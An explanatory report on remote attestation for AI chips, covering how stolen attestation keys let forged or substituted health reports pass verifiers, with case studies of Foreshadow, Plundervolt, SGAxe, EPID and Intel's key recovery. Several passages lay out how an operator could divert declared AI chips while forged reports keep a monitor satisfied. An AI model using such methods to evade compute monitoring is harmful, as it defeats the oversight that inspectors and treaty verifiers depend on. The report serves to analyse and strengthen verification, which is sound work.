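# Forged health reports from AI chips after their signing keys are stolen

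## What a signed chip report proves, and what a stolen key changes

In remote attestation, hardware signs a statement about its own state so that a distant party can check it. A hospital might use this to check what software a rented server is running before sending patient records there, and an employer might use it to keep laptops that fail the check off the office network. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues defined a common vocabulary for the procedure in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, produced for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

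The same procedure could also be used to track AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers two ways for governments to locate these chips. Inspectors can visit data centers and count the chips, or the chips can attest to their own location, for instance by answering servers around the world that time the replies. The second way needs no visits, but Scher and Thiergart say its main security issue is protecting each chip's private key, because anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

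Here, a health report is any regular message about a chip's identity, firmware, condition or use, whether or not the chip signs it. The attestation key is the secret key that hardware uses to sign its reports. The verifier is the party or service that checks a report and decides whether to accept it. A forged report has a valid signature, but its contents did not come from the hardware it names.

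### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a verifier wants to check one AI chip in a distant data center. It generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server that houses the chip. The chip measures its firmware by running the code through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short number that changes if even one bit of the data changes. It then puts the measurements, the nonce and some facts about its configuration into a report and signs the report with its attestation key. Software on the server sends the report back to the verifier. The server's operator can read or block the report but cannot change it without invalidating the signature.

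This kind of signature uses a secret key to sign and a public key, which anyone may hold, to check the signature. The verifier also needs to know whose public key it is using, which it establishes through a certificate chain. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular chip. In a chain, each certificate's key signs the next certificate, starting from a manufacturer's key that the verifier already trusts. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works on Intel's server processors. A protected Intel program generates the attestation key, and a second program certifies that key with the provisioning certification key (PCK), which is specific to the platform. Intel issues a certificate for the PCK. Intel calls the signed report a quote, and its accompanying certificates include an identifier unique to the processor.

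A certificate can pass every other check even though the manufacturer has revoked it. Verifiers therefore check a revocation list, which is a published list of keys or certificates they must no longer accept, or query an online service. Nvidia runs such a service, which gives the status of device certificates in real time, according to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*. A verifier can also include a nonce in its query to this kind of service. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a matching nonce shows that the response is not a replay. Without a nonce, someone could save a "good" response from before the revocation and replay it afterward.

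Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the known-good measurements for each version of the firmware and driver. Nvidia signs these values and publishes them online. Its *Architecture Overview* calls them "golden" measurements.

Intel (2026) prints a sample result for two Nvidia Blackwell chips, with a separate line for each check. For each chip, the nonce matches, the signature verifies, the certificate chain is valid, the revocation status is "good", and the driver and firmware versions agree with their reference files. Both chips answered the same nonce, and each has its own identifying number. The certificates behind the reference values expire in late 2027, but the certificate behind each chip's signature expires on the last day of 9999. A stolen key with a certificate like that stays usable until somebody notices the theft and revokes the certificate.

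### Who signed, when, and what they claimed

The signature and certificate chain identify the signer only as someone who can use a key that the manufacturer certified for this chip. If the key has never left the chip, the signer must be the chip itself.

The nonce establishes freshness. An old report contains an old number, so replaying it fails. Birkholz and colleagues are careful about how much this shows. The verifier learns that the signing happened after it drew the nonce, but the measurements themselves may be much older, since a chip can measure its firmware at start-up and store the result. To limit their age, the verifier can apply the rule

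(t_check − t_nonce) + (t_sign − t_measure) < T

where T is the greatest age it will tolerate. The first bracket is the time since the verifier sent the nonce, and the second is the age of the measurement when the chip signed it. If the answer took 2 seconds and the chip gives an age of 40 seconds, the measurement is at most 42 seconds old, and a verifier with a limit of 60 accepts it. The first bracket comes from the verifier's own clock. The second is a number that the chip supplies, so it is worth only as much as the signature over it.

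A match with the reference values shows that the claimed state is approved, but even an accurate report can leave other things unverified. Intel notes that the certification service for SGX, its technology for running code in a protected part of memory, supplies no data for judging whether the program inside has the software fixes it needs. The report certifies what code is running but also gives no evidence of where it is running. In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) call this a blind spot.

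### Repeating the exchange

Each exchange reports the chip's state at one moment, and that state can change immediately afterwards. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024) gives the example of malware timed to erase itself before the next check. Continuous monitoring repeats the exchange, preferably at times the operator cannot predict. Services such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence repeatedly collect health reports from many chips.

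Repeated reporting also creates two signals that a single exchange lacks. One is the missed check-in, a scheduled report that does not arrive. Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog that uses this signal, a protected timer that forces a machine to restart if regular, fresh results about its health stop coming. According to *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, most protocols assume that a device that does not respond is compromised. The review adds that this is not always good enough, for example in hospitals and nuclear reactors, where operators cannot just disregard a silent device. A large AI data center has a milder version of the problem. Its chips also stop reporting during repairs and network faults, so if a monitor treated every silence as cheating, operators would soon ignore its alarms.

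The other signal is a change between reports that looks impossible, such as a firmware version that goes backwards or a count of operating hours that falls, even if each report looks fine on its own. The verifier can detect such changes only if it keeps old reports and can tell which ones came from the same chip.

### What fails once somebody has the key

A thief who copies a chip's signing key leaves the original in place, so the chip can keep working as before. But the thief can now write any report and sign it on an ordinary computer. The nonce prevents the replay of old reports, but it doesn't prevent forgery, because the thief receives each new nonce and can include it in a new report.

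| Check | Why a forged report passes | What could still make it fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonce | The forger includes the new nonce before signing | The answer comes late or not at all |
| Signature | The copied key signs as validly as the original | The verifier stops accepting the old key |
| Certificate chain | The certificates fit the key, whoever holds it | A certificate expires |
| Reference values | The forger claims an approved state | The forger's claims fall behind an update |
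| Revocation list | Nobody has reported the key yet | The manufacturer or registry revokes it |

Revocation has to wait until somebody discovers the theft. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) points out that even then, the victim has to report the compromise to the chip's manufacturer, which may take time to publish the revocation. Intel also has a broader procedure, TCB recovery, which gives patched machines new keys and marks the rest as out of date. A stolen key also weakens the age rule. The verifier still knows how long it waited for an answer, but the forger chooses the reported age of a measurement that never took place.

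Once a key is stolen, the verifier can rely only on evidence that doesn't depend on the key: the verifier's own clock, the number of reports it receives under each chip's name, and whether the reports' contents are plausible over weeks or months. How much this evidence helps depends on what the real chip is doing while the forger sends reports.

### Double reporting, substitution and relay

In double reporting, the real chip and the forger both send reports. The verifier may receive two answers where it expected one, or two histories that cannot both be true, such as a chip that is idle and fully loaded in the same minute. This is probably the easiest case to notice, provided that both sets of reports reach the same verifier and identify the chip they claim to come from. If they go to different verifiers, neither will notice a conflict until they compare records.

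In substitution, the real chip stops reporting and the forger sends reports in its place. The verifier gets one report per check-in, on time, with nothing to contradict it. An outside thief would have trouble arranging this, because the chip's owner would have to stop the real reports. For AI chips, though, the owner may well be the forger. Scher and Thiergart consider well-resourced states trying to evade an agreement. Such a state could move a declared chip to undeclared work while forged reports continue in the chip's name. There would be no gap in the reports, except perhaps a short one at the handover. The verifier would have to find something wrong in the reports' contents or get evidence about the chip from another source.

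In a relay attack, formerly called a cuckoo attack, the attacker passes off a genuine report from one machine as another's. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes how the attacker forwards the verifier's request to a legitimate machine, obtains valid evidence there, and presents it as evidence about the machine in question. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019), drawing on earlier work, distinguishes between checking that genuine secure hardware exists somewhere and checking that it is in a particular device. Ordinary attestation checks only that the hardware exists somewhere.

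Relay needs no stolen key. A relayed report is not forged, because its contents came from the hardware that signed it. Relay is therefore more work than forging reports with a copied key, which takes no special hardware. The attacker has to keep a healthy machine running the approved software, and that machine has to answer every new nonce.

### One key for every impostor, or one key per chip

The damage a single stolen key can do depends on which devices the verifier trusts. Birkholz and colleagues describe two arrangements. The verifier can hold the manufacturer's key and trust every device the manufacturer vouches for, or it can hold the keys of particular devices and trust only those. They add that the first arrangement is a poor choice when only some devices should have access. Their example is a company that wants to allow its own laptops on its network, but not every healthy laptop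 of the same make.

If a verifier accepts any genuine chip, one stolen key can serve any number of impostors. A hundred ordinary computers can each use a copy of the key to pass as a genuine chip. If the certificates identify the chip, all hundred appear under one identity, and a verifier that keeps records could detect the duplicates. A verifier that checks only whether each chip is genuine would miss them. Records might not help with EPID, Intel's earlier signature scheme, because an EPID signature proves that the signer belongs to a group of chips and can hide which chip signed. Some blockchain networks admit any machine with a valid report. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes researchers who used forgery to join one such network's test version in 2025. They recommended "not allowing arbitrary entities to join as trusted nodes".

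A registry of named chips limits which stolen keys an attacker can use. In Sakurai's design, the organization that runs a set of machines signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier, and the verifier accepts a report only if the identifier behind it matches the certificate. The manufacturer's certificate ties each key to the processor it came from, so an attacker can impersonate a registered chip only with that chip's own key. The same check blocks reports relayed from an unregistered machine. Google already offers a similar service, according to Flashbots, a blockchain research group. Anyone can use a public lookup to check whether the processor identifier in an Intel quote belongs to a Google host.

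Suppose extracting a key takes one skilled person a day. An operator who wants to fake 1,000 chips needs one day's work if the verifier accepts any genuine chip, and 1,000 days' work if the verifier requires 1,000 registered ones.

The registry makes forgery harder but does not prevent it. Sakurai assumes that the attacker cannot physically reach the registered machines, which is reasonable when the registrant is a cloud company guarding its customers' data. Under an agreement to limit AI development, however, the suspect may own the data center and every registered chip in it. The registry then still blocks outsiders and keys from unregistered chips, but the owner can extract keys from its own registered chips, although this takes a long time.

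Registries also become outdated. Intel has proposed signed statements that tie a platform's identifier to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines their format, which has no built-in way to revoke a single statement. Intel's tool makes each statement valid for five years unless the issuer chooses another term. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a dishonest operator could therefore carry an endorsed machine out of the building, and it would keep passing checks until the endorsement expired or somebody corrected the inventory.

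The count of one theft per chip also holds only if keys leak one at a time, from finished chips. Some manufacturers generate keys outside the device and copy them in at the factory, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that the generator and the path to the device then also need protection. A thief with access to that path could collect the keys of many named chips at once, and a registry would accept all of those keys.

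## Foreshadow (2018): forged quotes that could not be traced to a machine

Intel designed SGX to keep a program's secrets safe even on a computer whose owner is hostile. SGX gives each program protected memory, called an enclave. Intel wrote a few enclaves itself, including the quoting enclave, which holds the machine's attestation key and uses it to sign quotes.

Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018), in *Foreshadow*, extracted that key by exploiting a flaw in how Intel processors execute instructions ahead of time, which let software read an enclave's memory. They then signed counterfeit quotes for code running outside SGX, under their full control, and a remote party accepted the quotes as proof of a genuine enclave. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that Intel's own attestation service approved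 the counterfeits. SGX verifiers relied on that service to check quotes, so they had no stricter check available.

A quote identifies a program by a hash of its code, and whoever holds the attestation key can sign any hash. The researchers could therefore pose as any SGX program, including programs that had never run on the machine they attacked. In one of their examples, a user trusts a forged quote from a cryptocurrency wallet and sends a private key, which the forger receives. A forger could also invent the results of a computation that never took place.

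Van Bulck and colleagues say a victim is "not likely" to be able to detect the attack, which leaves nothing in typical log files. Installing a malicious driver might leave an entry, but an attacker who controls the operating system can probably alter the log afterward. The logs would be of little use to a remote verifier anyway, because the machine's operator controls them. The attacker also forges the quotes later and can do so on another computer. The best remaining evidence is the verifier's own record of the quotes it has received, but SGX's signature scheme limited what that record could show.

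### How EPID hides the signer

The obvious way to authenticate a chip is to give it its own key pair and certificate, but a certificate identifies one device, so a verifier can use it to follow that device from one transaction to the next. Brickell and Li (2009), who worked at Intel, describe this problem in *Enhanced Privacy ID* and present EPID as their alternative. Intel later built SGX's attestation service around EPID to protect users' privacy.

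In EPID, one public key matches many private keys. Intel, as the issuer, sets up a group and publishes the group's public key. Each member device has its own private key. A verifier uses the group public key to check a signature and learns that some member made it, but not which one. For SGX, Intel put a million processors of the same type in each group.

A member's private key contains a secret number, f, and a credential from Intel that certifies f. In Brickell and Li's design, the device chooses f and Intel issues the credential without seeing f. In Intel's introduction to EPID, the issuer instead generates the members' keys and then destroys its copies. Either way, Intel keeps no list of members' keys.

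To sign, the device picks a number B, called the base, and computes

K = B^f

using a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work backward from B and K to f. It sends B and K with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the signer holds a valid credential for some f and used the same f to compute K.

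A small example shows how this hides the signer. Suppose f is 7 and K is the remainder when B^f is divided by 23. If the device picks B = 3, then B^f is 2,187 and K = 2. If it picks B = 4 for its next signature, K = 8. The verifier receives the pairs (3, 2) and (4, 8). With numbers this small, anyone could find the 7 by trial and error. Real EPID uses numbers of about 256 bits, which makes it infeasible to tell whether two such pairs share an exponent.

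This is the unlinkable mode, in which the device picks a new random base every time. In the linkable mode, the device computes the base by hashing the verifier's name, so the base never changes for that verifier. If the name hashes to 6, our device sends that verifier K = 3 with every signature. Brickell and Li call this K a pseudonym. A verifier whose name hashes to 9 would get K = 4 from the same device, and the two verifiers could not tell that the 3 and the 4 came from one device.

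Each SGX verifier had to choose between linkable and unlinkable quotes when it registered with Intel's service. According to Intel's API specification, the service rejected any quote of the other type, so a forger could not use unlinkable quotes against a verifier that had chosen linkable ones.

### What Intel must know to revoke a key

Intel's service checked each quote against lists of revoked private keys, signatures and groups. It could not revoke a chip by listing its certificate, as a certificate system can, because EPID has no individual certificates.

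| Route | What Intel needs | What the revocation blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By private key | The stolen key itself | Every signature made with that key |
| By signature | One signature that it believes came from a stolen key | New signatures from the key behind that signature |
| By group | A reason to distrust the whole group | Every member, honest or not |

Revocation by private key works when a thief publishes the key or somebody finds a copy. Suppose Intel learns that f = 7 has leaked. A verifier raises the base from each signature to the power 7 and compares the result with K. The pair (3, 2) matches, so the verifier rejects it. An honest member with f = 5 would have sent (3, 13), which does not match.

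The same test works on old signatures, so listing a key removes the anonymity of everything it ever signed. Brickell and Li say in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation* (2010) that they intended this as a penalty for the revoked platform. An investigator could also use the test to search stored quotes and count those signed with the stolen key. In SGX the investigator would need Intel's help, because the quoting enclave encrypts each EPID signature so that only the attestation provider can read it, as Dall, De Micheli and colleagues explain in *CacheQuote* (2018). The count would also include both genuine and forged quotes, because the original machine and the thief use the same f.

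A careful thief will not publish the key, but Intel can still revoke it by signature, without learning f. Intel lists the B and K from a suspect signature, and each member that signs afterward must prove that its own f does not produce that pair. If Intel lists (4, 8), the member with f = 5 can give the proof because its f turns 4 into 12, but anyone using f = 7 cannot, because 7 turns 4 into 8.

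But Intel first has to find out which signature was bad. Brickell and Li's example is a media server that gives each genuine device a unique key for decrypting films. A thief uses a stolen EPID key to obtain a film key and puts the film key into piracy software. When investigators find the software, they extract the film key and look up the signature that the thief used to get it. A monitor that only collects health reports gives out nothing that could be traced this way, so a forged report could stay in its records and never be identified. *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation* describes a related difficulty for a service provider that wants to revoke a misbehaving user but has only an anonymous credential.

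Revoking a group requires the least knowledge but does the most damage, since in SGX one theft could cut off a million processors. Intel suggests creating a new group, moving the uncompromised members into it and then revoking the old one. Intel would have to decide which members are uncompromised, and it can't determine that from their EPID signatures. In TCB recovery, it decides by whether a processor has been patched.

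Brickell and Li expected key extraction to be rare. They wrote in 2010 that if a device kept its key in secure hardware, only a physical attack could extract it, but Foreshadow did it with software alone. In 2009 they noted that if a thief extracts a key and never uses it, Intel can probably never revoke it. An unused key does no harm, but a thief could save one for later and leave no evidence until the first forgery.

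### Does one stolen key undermine all of SGX?

Van Bulck and colleagues claim that a single compromised machine is enough to erode trust in the entire SGX ecosystem. They argue that a verifier cannot tell which key signed a quote, so one leaked key can sign quotes for any number of fake machines until Intel revokes it.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose each machine in a group of N has a probability p of losing its key, and that the thefts are independent. The probability that at least one key in the group has leaked is

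1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million and N is a million, this comes to about 63%. When a verifier knows which chip signed a quote, only that chip's key matters, and the chance that it was stolen is one in a million. In unlinkable mode, any stolen key in the group could have signed the quote, and the chance that the group contains one is 63%. The chance that a particular quote is forged is different, because it also depends on how often the thief uses the key, which the verifier cannot measure.

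"Entire ecosystem" is slightly too broad for one stolen key, because an EPID signature reveals its group, and the thief can pose only as a member of the group that the key came from. If Intel knew which group that was, it could rule out forgeries made with that key in all the other groups. This would have helped little in 2018, because the flaw affected every SGX-capable Core processor in two generations, Skylake and Kaby Lake, and thieves could have taken keys from any of their groups.

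A stolen key harms people who rely on a forged quote, such as those who send secrets to an impostor. It does not unlock enclaves on other people's machines. A service that already knew its machines by other means, and accepted quotes only from them, would have faced less risk from an outside thief.

Anjuna, which sells software for SGX, quotes the researchers as saying that Foreshadow exploits an implementation bug and does not undermine SGX's architectural design. That seems right for the protection of enclave memory, which Intel could restore with a patch, but it is less reassuring for attestation. EPID was designed to hide which signer produced a signature, so the next stolen key would be just as useful as this one. In their conference slides, the researchers advised designers to avoid single points of failure.

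### What a monitor cannot see in unlinkable mode

In an example from Intel's introduction to EPID, a verifier that checks a hundred valid signatures cannot tell whether a hundred devices signed once each or one device signed a hundred times. This protects a laptop owner's privacy, but it also deprives anyone watching for forged reports of the most useful evidence.

Suppose a monitor uses unlinkable EPID signatures to check 1,000 AI chips every hour. The operator moves 300 of the chips to undeclared work, steals the key of one chip that stays behind and uses it to sign the 300 missing reports. The monitor still receives 1,000 valid reports an hour and cannot tell that 301 of them were signed with the same key.

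Changes over time are just as hard to detect. If one report gives firmware version 5 and a later one gives version 4, one chip may have reverted to older firmware, or the reports may have come from two chips on different versions. The monitor cannot determine which from the signatures. A better algorithm would not help, because any algorithm that could reliably match two signatures to one signer would break EPID.

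Adding a serial number to each report would not help much either, because the forger writes the contents. One stolen key could validly sign 300 reports with 300 different serial numbers. An account name that the operator supplies could be faked in the same way.

The monitor can still find some evidence of forgery by looking at the whole fleet. It can count the reports, and if 1,000 chips appear to have sent 1,050, something is wrong. It can also check whether the share of chips on new firmware rises after an update. These checks might catch an outside thief whose reports are added to the genuine ones, but an operator who controls both the real chips and the forgeries can keep the totals right.

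Intel could not identify the signer on the monitor's behalf. Dall and colleagues explain that EPID is meant to keep signatures unlinkable even if the issuer and the verifier work together. They give the example of the messaging service Signal, which used SGX to check users' contact lists privately and chose unlinkable attestation so that the attestation provider could not tell which servers ran the service. Dall and colleagues found that Intel's implementation leaked enough information for a malicious attestation provider to recover f and link a machine's signatures. A monitor could hardly depend on this leak, though, because it was a security flaw for Intel to fix.

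The conflict between privacy and traceability is probably less severe for AI chips than for laptops. A laptop owner has good reasons to stop websites from tracking the computer, but a data center that has already declared its chips to a monitor has much less reason to hide which chip sent each report. Intel's later attestation system, DCAP, ties each quote to a particular platform.

### How far linkable mode repairs this

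Linkable mode gives the monitor back its count. For each valid quote, Intel's service returned a pseudonym that stayed the same whenever the same key signed for the same verifier. In the example of the 1,000 chips, the two modes would produce these hourly records:

| What the operator does | Unlinkable mode | Linkable mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports honestly | 1,000 valid quotes | 1,000 pseudonyms, once each |
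| Diverts 300 chips and uses one stolen key | 1,000 valid quotes | 700 pseudonyms, one of them 301 times |
| Diverts 300 chips and uses the key of each | 1,000 valid quotes | 1,000 pseudonyms, once each |

The middle case becomes easy to detect within the first hour. Brickell and Li describe a similar use for linkability, in which a server should give each device only one key. They point out that without linkability, a thief with one stolen EPID key could collect many keys from the server.

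The monitor can also follow each pseudonym over time and notice impossible changes. It can act without waiting for Intel, because Intel's EPID software lets a verifier keep its own blocklist if members have agreed to let the verifier track them. Because linkable quotes allow such tracking, Intel warned verifiers that using them might require users' consent.

Linkable mode does little to prevent substitution, the last row of the table. Each forged report carries the pseudonym of the chip it replaces, so the history under that pseudonym continues unbroken. The operator does need 300 keys instead of one, which is a serious obstacle if each extraction takes a day of skilled work. The obstacle would be much smaller with a software attack like Foreshadow, because an operator could run the same program on many of its own machines at once.

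Linkable quotes also don't identify the individual platform. A monitor that sees one pseudonym 301 times knows that something is wrong but not which machine to inspect. It could fix this by recording each chip's pseudonym while an inspector stands beside the chip, which would give that monitor a registry of named chips. The registry would need redoing whenever chips received new EPID keys, because a new f produces a new pseudonym. A switch from real to forged reports would be easiest to hide then.

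Finally, pseudonyms match only within one verifier's records. If a thief uses a stolen key once with each of 50 verifiers, each sees one ordinary device, and the verifiers cannot discover the reuse by comparing pseudonyms. An AI agreement that relied on several independent monitors would have to give them all the same name to hash. Otherwise, they could not detect a chip that reported to two of them at once.

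### From the first warning to the end of the old keys

A team at KU Leuven in Belgium notified Intel of the flaw on January 3, 2018. A second team, from the Technion, the University of Michigan, the University of Adelaide and the Australian research group Data61, found it independently and reported it on January 23. The researchers published their paper in August 2018.

During those months, stolen keys could work while most verifiers did not know that theft was possible. Two teams had made the same discovery within about three weeks of each other, so a third party could also have made it and kept quiet. If nobody has identified a real forgery from that period, that is only weak evidence that none occurred, because the attack left few traces and the quotes did not identify their signers.

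Old keys could still work after Foreshadow was published. Intel had to change the processors' microcode, the low-level instructions built into the chip, because SGX treats the operating system as untrusted and a software patch alone could not protect SGX. It then had to replace the old keys through TCB recovery. Intel's attestation service could mark a group as out of date and return the numbers of the relevant security advisories, and Intel emailed registered verifiers about revocation updates. The researchers' website, their 2019 paper and their slides do not give the date when Intel stopped accepting the old keys. A key stolen in January 2018 could have produced acceptable quotes for at least seven months, plus however long Intel took to retire the old keys after publication.

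## Plundervolt and SGAxe (2019 and 2020): how trust was restored after a break

Two more attacks on SGX, Plundervolt and SGAxe, followed Foreshadow within two years, and Intel answered both by replacing attestation keys. Only SGAxe had stolen such keys. Plundervolt made the processor calculate wrongly, which is a different problem for anyone relying on a report.

### Plundervolt recovered keys but forged no quotes

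Many processors let system software adjust their supply voltage to save power. *Plundervolt* (Murdock, Oswald and colleagues) showed that someone who controls the operating system can briefly lower the voltage while an enclave is working, causing some multiplications and encryption steps to give wrong results. SGX encrypts and checks enclave memory, but the checks do not catch these errors because they happen inside the processor, before the results reach memory. The researchers reported the flaw to Intel on June 7, 2019.

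A wrong result can reveal the key used to compute it. Murdock and colleagues recovered an RSA key, of the kind used for signatures, from a single faulty operation, and an AES encryption key in a couple of minutes. These keys belonged to small test enclaves that the researchers had built around standard cryptographic code, and neither was the attestation key in Intel's quoting enclave.

In another experiment, the researchers disturbed two processor instructions used in attestation, one that derives an enclave's secret keys and one that creates the local report an enclave needs before it can get a quote. Both produced wrong output, which doesn't help a forger because "the attestation will simply fail", as the researchers put it. They added that wrongly derived keys might reveal something about the processor's long-term secret, but left that question for future work. *Plundervolt* therefore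 contains no forged quote. *Risk Analysis of Intel’s SGX and Other TEEs* (2023), an independent review, agrees that the researchers did not break remote attestation, but considers it plausible that a well-engineered version of the attack could have.

Plundervolt could still make a genuine quote misleading. In one demonstration, an enclave checked whether a program's author was on an approved list. A faulty multiplication sent it to the wrong address, where it read an entry the attacker had written, and it approved an author it should have refused. The enclave's code had not changed, so a quote would have come from the right chip and contained the correct hash, even though the enclave's answer was wrong. If a monitoring program in an enclave multiplied power by hours to estimate how much work a server had done, an operator might corrupt the total in the same way without stealing any key.

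### A report covers only what it measures

To repair the flaw, Intel updated the BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer, to turn off software control of the voltage. It also updated the microcode so that attestation showed whether that control was off. Machines also derived different attestation keys depending on the setting at start-up. If the control was still on, verifiers received the status "configuration needed" and had to decide whether to accept the machine. Intel still lists that status for machines with an unlocked voltage setting.

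This was a sensible repair, because an operator who controls the operating system could otherwise have lied about the setting. But it blocked only one way of causing the fault. Murdock and colleagues warned that other power and clock controls might have the same effect. They also noted that the link between the processor and its voltage regulator appeared to have no authentication, so someone with physical access might be able to change the voltage there.

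In *VoltPillager*, Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues (2021) built a device that sends its own commands over this link, and used it to recover keys from cryptographic programs inside SGX. The attack worked on fully patched machines with all the countermeasures against software undervolting in place. The device cost $30, according to the *VoltPillager* project page. A report from one of these machines could correctly show that software voltage control was off while the device kept changing the voltage.

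A monitor should therefore read "up to date" as the result of a particular list of checks, which did not cover voltage changes made in hardware. Chen and colleagues suggest that the remedy may be to rethink SGX's assumption that the cloud provider is untrusted and has physical access. That might work for a cloud provider's customers, but not for a monitor that suspects the chips' owner.

Murdock and colleagues proposed running each enclave calculation twice and stopping if the results differ, which should catch faults caused by software or hardware. This works only if the attacker is unlikely to cause the same error twice, but they found that some faults were largely repeatable.

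### SGAxe and the bot that signed quotes on request

SGAxe did take attestation keys. On their website *CacheOut*, Van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues describe extracting them from a fully updated machine that Intel considered trusted. They signed their own quotes with the keys, and Intel's attestation service accepted them. Intel had long since revoked the keys that Foreshadow exposed, but a new flaw had exposed the replacements.

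The researchers also ran a Twitter bot that let anyone, even without an SGX machine, send a message and get back a quote signed with a stolen key. *CacheOut and SGAxe*, a slide deck by van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues, reports that the bot signed more than 100 quotes within two hours. To prevent abuse, the researchers fixed the developer's identity in the quotes so that a verifier expecting a particular company's program could have rejected them, but a thief would have no reason to include that safeguard.

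The slides also describe a possible attack on the messaging service Signal using stolen keys, though the researchers do not report carrying it out. Signal stored encrypted backups of users' contacts, partly protected by short PINs, on SGX servers that copied data to one another. An attacker with access to that network could present a forged quote for a fake server and ask for a copy of the data. The fake server would not enforce the enclave's limit on guesses, so the attacker could try PINs freely.

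Van Schaik and colleagues say verifiers still trusted the bot's key "for a whole month" after the paper's release. SGAxe came out with another attack, CrossTalk, on June 9, 2020, so that month would have ended around July 9. Intel's *Special Register Buffer Data Sampling Advisory* (2020), which covers CrossTalk, scheduled a TCB recovery for the third quarter of 2020. The Hacker News (2020) reported that the recovery for SGAxe would invalidate all previously signed attestation keys. These accounts are consistent, but none gives the day on which Intel's service first rejected the bot's quotes or specifies whether Intel revoked that key individually or retired it with all the others.

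A month seems like a long time to leave a key trusted when the people who stole it were advertising it. Under EPID, Intel could revoke a key by listing one of its signatures, and the bot had handed out more than 100. Van Schaik and colleagues blame the delay on BIOS updates, which users had to install before Intel could retire the old keys. That explains why the general recovery took time, but not why Intel didn't revoke this one key in the meantime. When the researchers who developed TEE.fail, a later attack on SGX, ran a similar bot in 2025, Intel responded by updating its revocation lists.

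Against a quieter thief, *CacheOut* advises people to be wary of "suspicious (but valid)" quotes, but offers no way to recognize one.

### TCB recovery, step by step

The trusted computing base, or TCB, is everything that must work correctly for SGX to be secure, including the processor, its microcode and Intel's own enclaves. *SoK*, a survey of SGX attacks and updates by Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, explains how Intel restores trust in the TCB. Suppose a flaw affects machines at security version 7.

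1. Intel releases a microcode patch. Computer and motherboard makers put it into BIOS updates, and owners install them.
2. The patch raises the machine's security version to 8. On EPID machines, the BIOS has to do this before the processor derives its keys. If the operating system loads the patch later, the version stays at 7. Intel has since let operating systems raise the version on DCAP machines.
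3. The machine derives new keys, and Intel certifies them. A processor can derive keys for its current version and older ones but not for newer ones, so a machine still at version 7 cannot produce version 8 keys.
4. Intel signs and publishes new verifier data, which lists the acceptable security versions for each type of processor.
5. Verifiers begin to use the new data, and quotes signed with version 7 keys come back as "out of date". This is enforcement. The grace period is the time that owners get to install the patch before it starts.

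The security version is harder to fake than most other parts of a report, because in DCAP it is part of the certificate that Intel issued for the platform's key. Someone with a stolen version 7 key cannot use it to claim version 8. A verifier that requires version 8 therefore rejects every key stolen from version 7, even if Intel never learned of the theft.

But it works only if the verifier acts on the status. PowerDVD, a program for playing Blu-ray discs, used SGX to protect the discs' decryption keys. Its maker could not expect customers to keep updating their BIOS, so it accepted out-of-date machines. According to *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the website for the *SoK* survey, researchers used Foreshadow to take attestation keys from an unpatched machine long after Intel had fixed the flaw. They then ran PowerDVD's enclaves outside SGX, and the service that supplied the disc keys could not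 detect this.

### How long the old keys stay good

Intel introduced grace periods because immediate enforcement could have cut off many honest users. Patches reached these users slowly. For the *SoK* survey, Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues searched six manufacturers' BIOS updates for fixes to six SGX flaws. The manufacturers' median patch times ranged from 25 days after public disclosure at HP to 125 at Lenovo, with a median of 52. These figures don't include the time owners took to install the patches.

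Under EPID, every verifier had the same grace period because all of them used Intel's service. According to its notice, Intel planned to close that service on April 2, 2025. DCAP verifiers check quotes themselves and have more choice. According to Intel's guidance, they can request new data marked "early" on the day of disclosure or wait for the standard data, which normally follows six to eight weeks later but which Intel can postpone. A verifier can also write its own rule based on the machine's status, the date of its security version and the advisories that Intel lists for it.

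The gap has varied a great deal:

| Flaw or recovery | Made public | When the old version stopped being acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SGAxe | June 9, 2020 | About a month later for the bot's key |
| ÆPIC Leak | August 9, 2022 | November 29, 2022 for some machines, January 2023 for popular servers and desktops |
| Downfall | August 8, 2023 | The same day for verifiers using early data, later in the year under general enforcement |
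| First 2024 recovery | March 12, 2024 | Up to 6 months later |
| Second 2024 recovery | November 12, 2024 | Up to 12 months later |

ÆPIC Leak exposed attestation keys, so attackers could use stolen keys to forge reports until Intel enforced the fix. Intel first planned enforcement for March 7, 2023, seven months after disclosure, but moved it forward after the *SoK* researchers raised the problem. The researchers who found the flaw had told Intel on December 5, 2021. Anyone who discovered it independently that day could have used stolen keys for 359 days before enforcement began. Earlier in 2022, Intel had also postponed enforcement of another set of fixes, planned for July 19, after the updates caused problems on some products. The new target was April 18, 2023, at the latest.

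Downfall let attackers read data that other programs, including enclaves, were processing. Intel had known about it for almost a year before disclosure. A verifier that used the early data could stop accepting unpatched machines on the day of disclosure, but one that relied on the general schedule had to wait.

The 2024 figures come from Beekman (2025), in *Act now*, written for Fortanix, which sells security software for SGX. Beekman says the valid versions of Intel's data were previously at most six weeks apart. Intel confirms in a forum post that the standard data stays at the previous recovery until 12 months have passed. The six-month figure rests on Beekman's account, and Intel's general guidance still gives six to eight weeks, with the exception for postponements.

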